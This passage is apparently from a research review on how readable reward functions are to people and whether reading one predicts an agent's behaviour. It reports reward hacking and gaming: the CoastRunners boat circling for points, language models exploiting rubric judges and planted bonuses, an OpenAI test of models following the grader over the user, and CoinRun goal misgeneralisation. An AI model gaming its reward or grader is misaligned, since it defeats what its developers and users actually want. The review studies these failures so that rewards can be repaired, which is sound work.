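| Across | 0.73 | −0.34 | 0.39 |
| Round | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 |

A viewer can see that the robot goes round because of the rug penalty, despite the later delivery.

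*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested such bars on 124 people who had never taken an AI course. Participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which of four objects it would attack, and then saw what it did. One group saw only the action. The other three also saw either the bars, saliency maps of what affected the forecasts, or both. At the end, everyone described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of facts about the agent.

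The group with both explanations wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with neither. Participants who saw the bars, with or without the maps, also wrote better descriptions than those who didn't. The evidence that the maps helped was weaker ($p = 0.09$).

The prediction results were less encouraging. Accuracy varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved with practice. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, every group sometimes scored no better than chance. On three decisions, the people with both explanations made the worst predictions and the people with neither made the best. Those with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. Some of them complained that there was too much to take in.

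Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted large penalties for attacking its own side even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had sometimes attacked at random during training, and its predictions still accounted for that possibility. This was an impressive discovery for people with no background in AI, but the fault was in the predictions, not in the reward function. The bars show the rewards an agent predicts, which can differ from those the reward function would give it.

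### Priorities and confidence

In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) tested whether people understand an agent better if they also see a well-chosen sample of its behaviour. They compared summaries of the moments when the choice of action mattered most with summaries of random moments, each shown with and without bars. After screening, 127 people judged agents driving on a motorway and 159 judged agents playing Pacman. Participants said which of two things an agent prioritised, such as speed or staying in the right-hand lane, or whether it favoured neither.

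The bars improved accuracy in both settings, but the summaries helped only in Pacman. Adding summaries to the bars did not significantly improve accuracy overall, though the combination may help when an agent's priorities are close. For example, one driving agent received 8 for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Its preference was identified by 55% of people who saw both explanations, compared with 44% for bars alone, 26% for summaries alone and 18% for neither. The groups were small, and the margins of error are wide.

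People who saw the bars were more accurate than people who saw the summaries, but no more confident or satisfied. A developer who asks users whether an explanation was helpful could therefore choose the one that leaves them less accurate.

In Pacman, the researchers had to work out the right answers about each agent's priorities from its forecasts and its play, rather than from the reward values. One agent was trained with a normal pill worth 1, a power pill 5 and a ghost at least 20, yet it concentrated on normal pills because the maze is full of them. Someone who read those values correctly would have got its priorities wrong. The bars displayed some of the forecasts used to determine the answers, and Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task may have suited the bars too well.

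### Showing people the reward itself

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) mainly argues that an instructor who can see where a robot has misunderstood the reward can correct it more efficiently. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications*, compared many ways of explaining a reward. Giving people the reward information directly worked well for both simple and complex rewards. But when rewards had more features, people understood them less well and found them more work. For complex rewards, grouping related features reduced the workload, and it supported understanding better than any method except giving the information directly.

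A follow-up examined how much detail to show. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, used heat maps that gave several places the same colour. Let $X$ be a place, $Z$ its colour on the map and $Y$ its reward. Their method chooses the colours to maximise

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z).$$

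The first term measures how many bits of information the colour gives about the reward. The second measures the map's complexity by how much information the colour gives about the exact place. A larger $\beta$ penalizes detail more and so produces a simpler map.

If four places have rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and −0.2 and all have the same colour, the best guess for each is the average, 0.4, and the mean squared error is 0.26. With one colour for the first two places and another for the last two, the error falls to 0.01. Using four colours instead of two reduces the error to zero but doubles the complexity from one bit to two. Most readers would be better off with two colours.

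In the experiment, 51 people saw maps of a grid with 25 squares, coloured in up to eight regions. Some maps grouped squares by reward, and others grouped them by position, which hid the reward. Participants ranked features by importance and drew the path they thought would earn the most. The score for the path was

$$1 - \frac{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{drawn path})}{R(\text{best path}) - R(\text{worst path})},$$

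so if the best path earned 3, the worst −5 and the participant's path 1, the score would be 0.75.

People did worse when the map left out more information. The correlation between the map's error and the ranking score was −0.83 when rewards were scattered at random and −0.97 when they fell steadily with distance from one square. For the path score, the correlations were −0.68 and −0.63. Part of this result was inevitable, because nobody can rank two squares correctly if the map gives them the same colour and nothing else distinguishes them. People also found more detailed maps more work to use, though this effect was not significant for the steadily falling rewards alone.

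A second experiment, with 47 people, based the reward on colours instead of places. Participants looked up each colour's value on a chart, then planned a path through a separate grid of coloured samples. Better charts still improved their rankings but had no significant effect on their paths. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that having to transfer the information to another grid made planning harder. Goal maps drawn directly on a floor plan or camera image avoid that step, so the first experiment is encouraging for them. However, that experiment used rewards that the researchers had calculated exactly, whereas a learned goal map may be wrong.

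### Using the same concepts to train and to explain

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) uses one set of concepts both to reward an agent during training and to explain its moves to people. In the board game Connect 4, the concepts include blocking the opponent's win and making three in a row. A neural network matches each move to an explanation built from these concepts, and the agent earns extra reward when the network finds a relevant concept. After training, people see the explanation, for example that the agent chose a column because it controls the centre.

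The shaping reward helped the Connect 4 agent learn in about 200,000 fewer training steps, even though the network picked a wrong explanation 13.9% of the time. Das and colleagues then had 75 people play three games, watch an expert agent and play three more. Players who saw the concepts improved more than those who saw no explanation, only the agent's move, or the move with its estimated value.

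In another test, 105 people tried to land a simulated spacecraft. The full explanations did not help, because nearly every action had several reasons and the same reasons kept recurring. Players who saw explanations improved significantly more than players who saw none only when the system both removed the less urgent reasons and merged repeated ones.

This is good evidence that the explanations can teach people to play, but it doesn't show much about whether they understood the reward. The explanations left out how much each concept was worth, and nobody asked the players to work it out. Das and colleagues also scored the games with the reward functions they had used to train the agents, so a Connect 4 player could raise their score by making three in a row more often, even without winning more games.

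### Simpler formats, longer training and better tools

The discouraging results on formal rules may not apply to maps and sentences, which may be easier to understand. The heat-map experiment gives this some support, but its participants only had to find one good path, while the people checking rules had to rule out every bad one. A simpler format may not help with that harder task, since Siu and colleagues found no benefit from translating the rules into English. An instructor who wants to be sure that a reward never favours crossing the rug also has to rule out every bad path.

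Another objection is that the participants had too little training. Hurley and colleagues taught and tested people in a single session. They note that the strongest evidence for their teaching method comes from courses lasting a semester or longer. Earlier work cited by Siu and colleagues found that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. This is a reasonable defence of using formal rules with engineers, but not with someone who has just bought a household robot.

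The most promising reply is that software could find the difficult cases. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating behaviours that only just satisfy a rule. For the mug rule, the software might show the robot waiting beside the rug and then crossing it at step 11. The instructor would see the problem at once, without having to think of that behaviour themselves.

Two existing tools use examples to help people specify rules. With STL Debugger, described in *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), a user writes a formula, sees examples of what it means and revises it. Its developers found it useful for their own work on driving rules, even though they have a background in logic. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) removes the need to read formulas. The user labels example behaviours as acceptable or not,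 and the program discards every candidate rule that disagrees with a label. It then shows the user a behaviour on which the remaining candidates differ. The result can only be as good as the candidates, so if none of them mentions the rug, the program will not test for it.

### Rewards that instructors have not read

In the experiments on rules, bars and heat maps, the researchers chose the rewards and the rules, so the participants had no instructions of their own to compare them with. The people who developed rewards from instructions and feedback mostly judged for themselves how readable those rewards were. In the work that introduced the following rewards, the instructors did not get to read any of them.

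| Kind of reward | Who inspected it | Closest test with other readers |
|---|---|---|
| Goal maps, such as LingUNet's | The developers | Heat maps of known rewards, by Sanneman and colleagues |
| Reward trees learned from comparisons | The developers | Tree-shaped rules, by Siu and colleagues |
| Reward machines translated from instructions | The developers | Temporal rules, by Siu, Hurley and Greenman and colleagues |
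| Potentials shared between tasks | The developers | Heat maps again, though of rewards, not potentials |
| Reward programs, such as ROSETTA's | The developers and some roboticists | A proposed study, by Su and colleagues |
| Networks trained on running ratings, as in GUIDE | Nobody | None of these experiments |

An instructor might understand the reward better than a stranger would, because someone who cares about the rug will look for the line about it. But an instructor could also read their own intention into the reward. Siu and colleagues cite experiments in which even trained computer scientists fell back on everyday reasoning when a formal rule mentioned real things. Similarly, an instructor who knows what they meant by "keep off the rug" may not notice that the code checks only whether the robot's centre is on the rug.

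A study of how well people understand reward programs would be especially useful now that language models write so many of them. The roboticists' scores for ROSETTA's code measure their opinion of it, not how accurately they understood it. Su, Sun and Yu (2026), in *The End of Reward Engineering*, propose a more direct test with 60 people, divided equally among machine learning researchers, software engineers and experts in the application. Each person would see some objectives as about 20 lines of code and others as about two sentences of English. They would predict what the agent does in five new situations, find the cause of a failure shown on video and suggest a correction. Su and colleagues expect people to do better with the English descriptions, especially those who don't work in machine learning, but they give no results.

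The comparison could understate how useful the code is. An agent trained on a reward program learns from the code, including its mistakes, while the English may describe only what the program was supposed to do. If a mug robot runs one wheel along the edge of the rug, a person with the sentence "keep off the rug" can tell that something is wrong, but only a person with the code can find the line that allows it. The study would need several cases in which the code and the sentence disagree, and it should include the person who wrote the sentence.

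## Does a readable reward tell you what the agent will do

Suppose an instructor reads the mug robot's reward program, notices that it checks only the robot's centre, and can say exactly what every step will earn. The hope is that this kind of understanding makes agents safer. The argument has four premises:

1. Reading: the instructor reads the reward correctly.
2. Foresight: the instructor can work out which behaviour scores highest.
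3. Training: the trained agent behaves in that way.
4. Repair: if something is wrong, the instructor can correct it.

If all four conditions hold, an instructor can catch a harmful agent before anyone trains it. The experiments on formal rules already cast doubt on whether people read rewards correctly, but from here on we assume they read them perfectly.

### Foreseeing which behaviour scores highest

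OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game with a simple scoring rule. Players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but not for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and repeatedly hit the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

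Circling scores well for much the same reason as pacing in the corridor, but nobody could tell that from the scoring rule alone. Suppose a normal race takes 100 seconds and passes 40 targets, while each circle in the lagoon hits three. If a circle takes six seconds, the boat hits 50 targets in 100 seconds, which beats racing. If it takes ten seconds, the boat hits only 30. The best behaviour therefore depends on where the targets are, how fast they reappear and how tightly the boat turns. The case doesn't prove that the researchers would have failed to work out the best strategy, since they apparently never tried, but it does show that a simple score can seem too obvious to check.

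Written rubrics have the same problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained a small language model on medical and science questions, using another model to judge whether each answer met the criteria. A panel of three stronger models checked the judge's decisions. With a weak judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly credited medical criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

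But even with the stronger judge, the answers were not good. When the panel used the medical rubrics, it preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without them it preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight depended on an answer containing something, and only 8.6% on it avoiding errors or other faults. The evidence for this is correlational, but if the explanation is right, a doctor could agree with every line of such a rubric and still not notice what it leaves out.

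The rubric also leaves out the judge's own preferences. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences by adding a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had one irrelevant feature, such as self-praise or certain words. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, starting anywhere between training steps 68 and 478. It began exploiting a bonus for certain words at step 116 in one set of tasks and at step 460 in the other. After training on health questions with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on a health benchmark, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bonus. Someone who knew about the bonus could have guessed what might go wrong, but could not easily have predicted whether or when it would.

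### How closely a stand-in must match

A written reward that ranks behaviours sensibly can still fail the hackability test of Skalse and colleagues. A reward fails this test if any change of policy raises it while making things worse for the instructor. So even with a sensible ranking, the instructor may still need to foresee the exact behaviour.

| Behaviour | Value to the instructor | Value under the written reward |
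|---|---|---|
| Clean delivery | 1 | 1 |
| Delivery across the rug | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| No delivery | 0 | 0 |

Both columns give the same order. An unreliable robot that makes a clean delivery 60% of the time and otherwise delivers nothing has an average value of 0.6 in both columns. A robot that always crosses the rug is worth 0.5 to the instructor but 0.7 under the written reward. The instructor therefore prefers the unreliable robot, while the written reward is higher for the one that crosses the rug.

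Only a value of exactly 0.5 for the rug delivery rules out every such reversal. The same reasoning applies to any other behaviour between the best and the worst, so the two rewards must agree on how good each one is, and therefore rank all policies identically. The unreliable robot decides at the start of each episode whether to deliver, but Skalse and colleagues prove that the result also holds for policies that randomise at every step, and that it still holds if we consider only nearly optimal policies. If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, however, there is always a safe stand-in that is not equivalent to the true reward.

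An instructor who reads the weights can judge whether their order is sensible, but can hardly tell whether a weight of 0.5 should be 0.7. Training may never produce the bad change of policy that the theorem describes, so the theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Skalse and colleagues recommend training a policy on learned rewards in a safe setting, then testing it before anyone relies on it.

In *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw (2025) defines reward hacking as pursuing the stand-in reward in a way that takes the agent outside a reference set of behaviours and makes it worse at the true objective. To prevent this, Laidlaw proposes that the agent pursue the stand-in while staying close to the reference behaviour. This would also make it easier for the instructor to foresee what the agent will do, since they would mostly have to consider behaviour they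 already know.

### Agents that learn something else

Even if an instructor correctly identifies the best-scoring behaviour, the agent may not learn it. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards in their grid with food and water, each consisting of four numbers. One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, agents were not hungry for an average of roughly 87,000 to 102,000 training steps. With 0.99, the average was only about 5,000 to 20,000. Changing the discount factor or the learning rate also changed the ranking of the rewards almost completely. The correlation between rankings was 0.04 to 0.12, where 1 would mean the same order.

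The experts in Booth and colleagues' study also tended to overfit, tuning a reward to the learning algorithm they were using. The researchers took 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, and retrained agents on all of their rewards with three standard algorithms. For 15 of the 22, a discarded reward did much better than the submitted one with at least one algorithm. One participant discarded a reward that kept an agent fed for 138,092 steps in this test and submitted one that kept it fed for 1,031. The submitted reward may still have suited the participant's own algorithm, but nobody could tell that from its four numbers.

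Those agents learned too slowly or not at all. In other cases an agent learns well but pursues the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example is from the video game CoinRun, where an agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). The reward was correct and very easy to read, but anyone who relied on it to predict the agent's behaviour would have been wrong.

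The mug robot could make the same mistake if it practised only in houses where the instructor sits by the window. Taking the mug to the instructor and taking it to the window would then earn the same reward at every step of training, so if the instructor later sat on the sofa, the robot might still carry the mug to the window.

A few houses where the instructor is elsewhere might not prevent this. If they make up one house in a thousand, a robot that always goes to the window loses only 0.1% of its average return, and slightly imperfect training could easily leave this behaviour uncorrected. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goal misgeneralisation is possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it minimises worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return, so the window robot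 has a large regret in the unusual houses, however rare they are. In grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust than standard training, although they did not always find the policy that minimises worst-case regret.

More recent experiments show that an agent's behaviour depends heavily on its training history. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them on a second object. They tested each agent in mazes with two objects, many of which it had never seen. The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young used some of an agent's choices to give each object a score. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often.

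Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of the first object after training on the second. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the training order could change the final preferences considerably. An instructor could therefore read both rewards correctly and still not know what the agent would prefer. These are toy mazes, and the rewards left most of the test choices open, so the agents' preferences did not really conflict with the rewards. Encouragingly, Brown and Young could also predict many of the preferences with a simple model, but doing so requires knowing the training history as well as the reward.

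A language model might also learn to do whatever it believes its grader rewards. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test in which researchers train a model to believe that the grader rewards one thing and the user or developer wants the opposite, then see which it follows. If a model follows the grader, its behaviour depends on what it believes the reward is, and that belief may differ from the reward the instructor has read.

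### Comparing a reward with the instructor's ranking

An instructor who can't foresee the best behaviour may still be able to say which of several examples is better. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turn such judgements into a score for the reward, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient:

$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

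$P$ is the number of pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they rank in opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward, and $Y_0$ is the number that tie only for the person. The coefficient ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement. Potential-based shaping does not change it, as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same states.

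In their example, a reward gives a car 10 for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A risky driver who arrives safely 90% of the time and otherwise crashes earns $0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 50 = 4$ on average. The reward ranks risky driving above staying parked, but most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6 \approx 0.67$.

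The coefficient doesn't distinguish harmless disagreements from serious ones. Swapping the two worst behaviours in a list of four gives 0.67, and so does swapping the two best, although only the second swap would train the agent to do the wrong thing. The coefficient also covers only the behaviours on the list. If the list for the boat race had contained only ordinary races, the score could have been high. Muslimani and colleagues suggest collecting varied examples from agents partly trained on different rewards, which would give the list some chance of including a loop like the one in the lagoon.

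Eleven people with experience of reinforcement learning tested the coefficient, using the grid with food and water. They saw 12 ranked behaviours, then repeatedly chose which of two rewards fitted the ranking better. They chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. Guessing would give 50%.

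The 65% figure is probably the most direct measurement available of how well people can predict an agent's behavior from its reward. The participants were specialists reading four numbers, and more than half did no better than chance. One found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess". However, the ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so nobody had to produce it. A real expert's ranking would take time and contain mistakes.

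Choosing between two finished rewards is easier than correcting one. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. All 11 could see how their weights scored pairs of example landings, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five ($p = 0.042$).

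The groups are very small. The reported average and standard error for the five participants imply that one person's reward worked almost every time and the other four people's rewards almost never did. Even with the coefficient, participants changed the weights 44 times on average, and more than a third of the landings missed the pad.

Software can take over the correction. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, add a learned term $g$ to the written reward:

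$$R_{\text{repaired}}(s,a,s') = R_{\text{written}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s').$$

The method trains an agent on the current reward, then collects a judgement of whether the agent's behaviour or a reference policy's is better. If the written reward already ranks the two the same way, a penalty keeps $g$ close to zero. Otherwise, the method mainly lowers the reward for the rejected behaviour. For the mug robot, $g$ would reduce the reward for crossing the rug and leave the reward for most other steps unchanged.

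On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, with preferences simulated by a program, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a whole reward from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. But because $g$ is a neural network, the instructor can no longer read the repaired reward that trains the agent, only the written reward it started from.

### Finding faults nobody foresaw

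The best defence of readable rewards is that they can help people diagnose bad behaviour, even if they don't help people predict it. Nobody has to predict that the boat will circle the lagoon if a person who sees it circling can find the cause in the scoring rule. On this view, a readable reward is useful for the same reason as readable source code. Programmers don't foresee every bug, but they can usually find one once the program misbehaves.

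There is some evidence that a readable reward can tell you what the agent will do. Knox and colleagues applied eight simple sanity checks to published rewards for autonomous driving and found flaws in nearly all of them. They could do this only because the papers had written the rewards out. Bewley and colleagues traced a suspicious value in a reward tree to a single time step. However, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that one of the most important checks on driving rewards, whether they encourage unwanted behaviour, is impractical to do by hand, and it calls for automatic tests.

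Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a test for rubrics in *RubricArmor*. A language model first acts as an attacker, writing an answer that meets every criterion but is still bad. It then takes a separate role as judge, and if it confirms the fault, it revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checked only that the answer named Paris. An answer that also placed Paris in Asia got full marks until the rubric was revised to check the location.

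The repaired rubrics gave the better of two answers the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go. Without the instruction to exploit the rubric, the figure was 72.8%, so deliberately looking for loopholes helped. Models trained on the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. These results are good evidence that written criteria are easy to repair one at a time. But language models did all the reading, so the results are only weak evidence that an instructor could do the same.

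Somebody also has to notice that the behaviour is bad. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) checks for this during training by having a stronger judge regrade the model's answers every 20 steps. A growing gap between the training judge's scores and the stronger judge's scores is a warning sign, although the stronger judge can be wrong too.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example of the whole process in practice. ChatGPT began mentioning goblins and gremlins unusually often in its metaphors, and researchers first clearly saw the pattern in November 2025. They later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. When they compared training outputs with and without these creatures, they found that the reward for the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of datasets. OpenAI removed that reward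 and filtered the training data.

The case supports the defenders, since people found a fault that nobody had foreseen. But the researchers found it because they could check one reward signal separately from the others, not by reading the reward. The same check would work if each signal came from an opaque network. The repair also came too late for GPT-5.5, which had already started training, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the habit. By then the habit had spread to responses without the Nerdy personality, where that reward had never applied.

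Reading the reward helps least when the reward is correct. Someone who watches the CoinRun agent run past the coin and then reads the reward will find nothing in it to fix. The remedy is to train the agent on levels with the coin in different places, and a person has to look at the levels to think of that.
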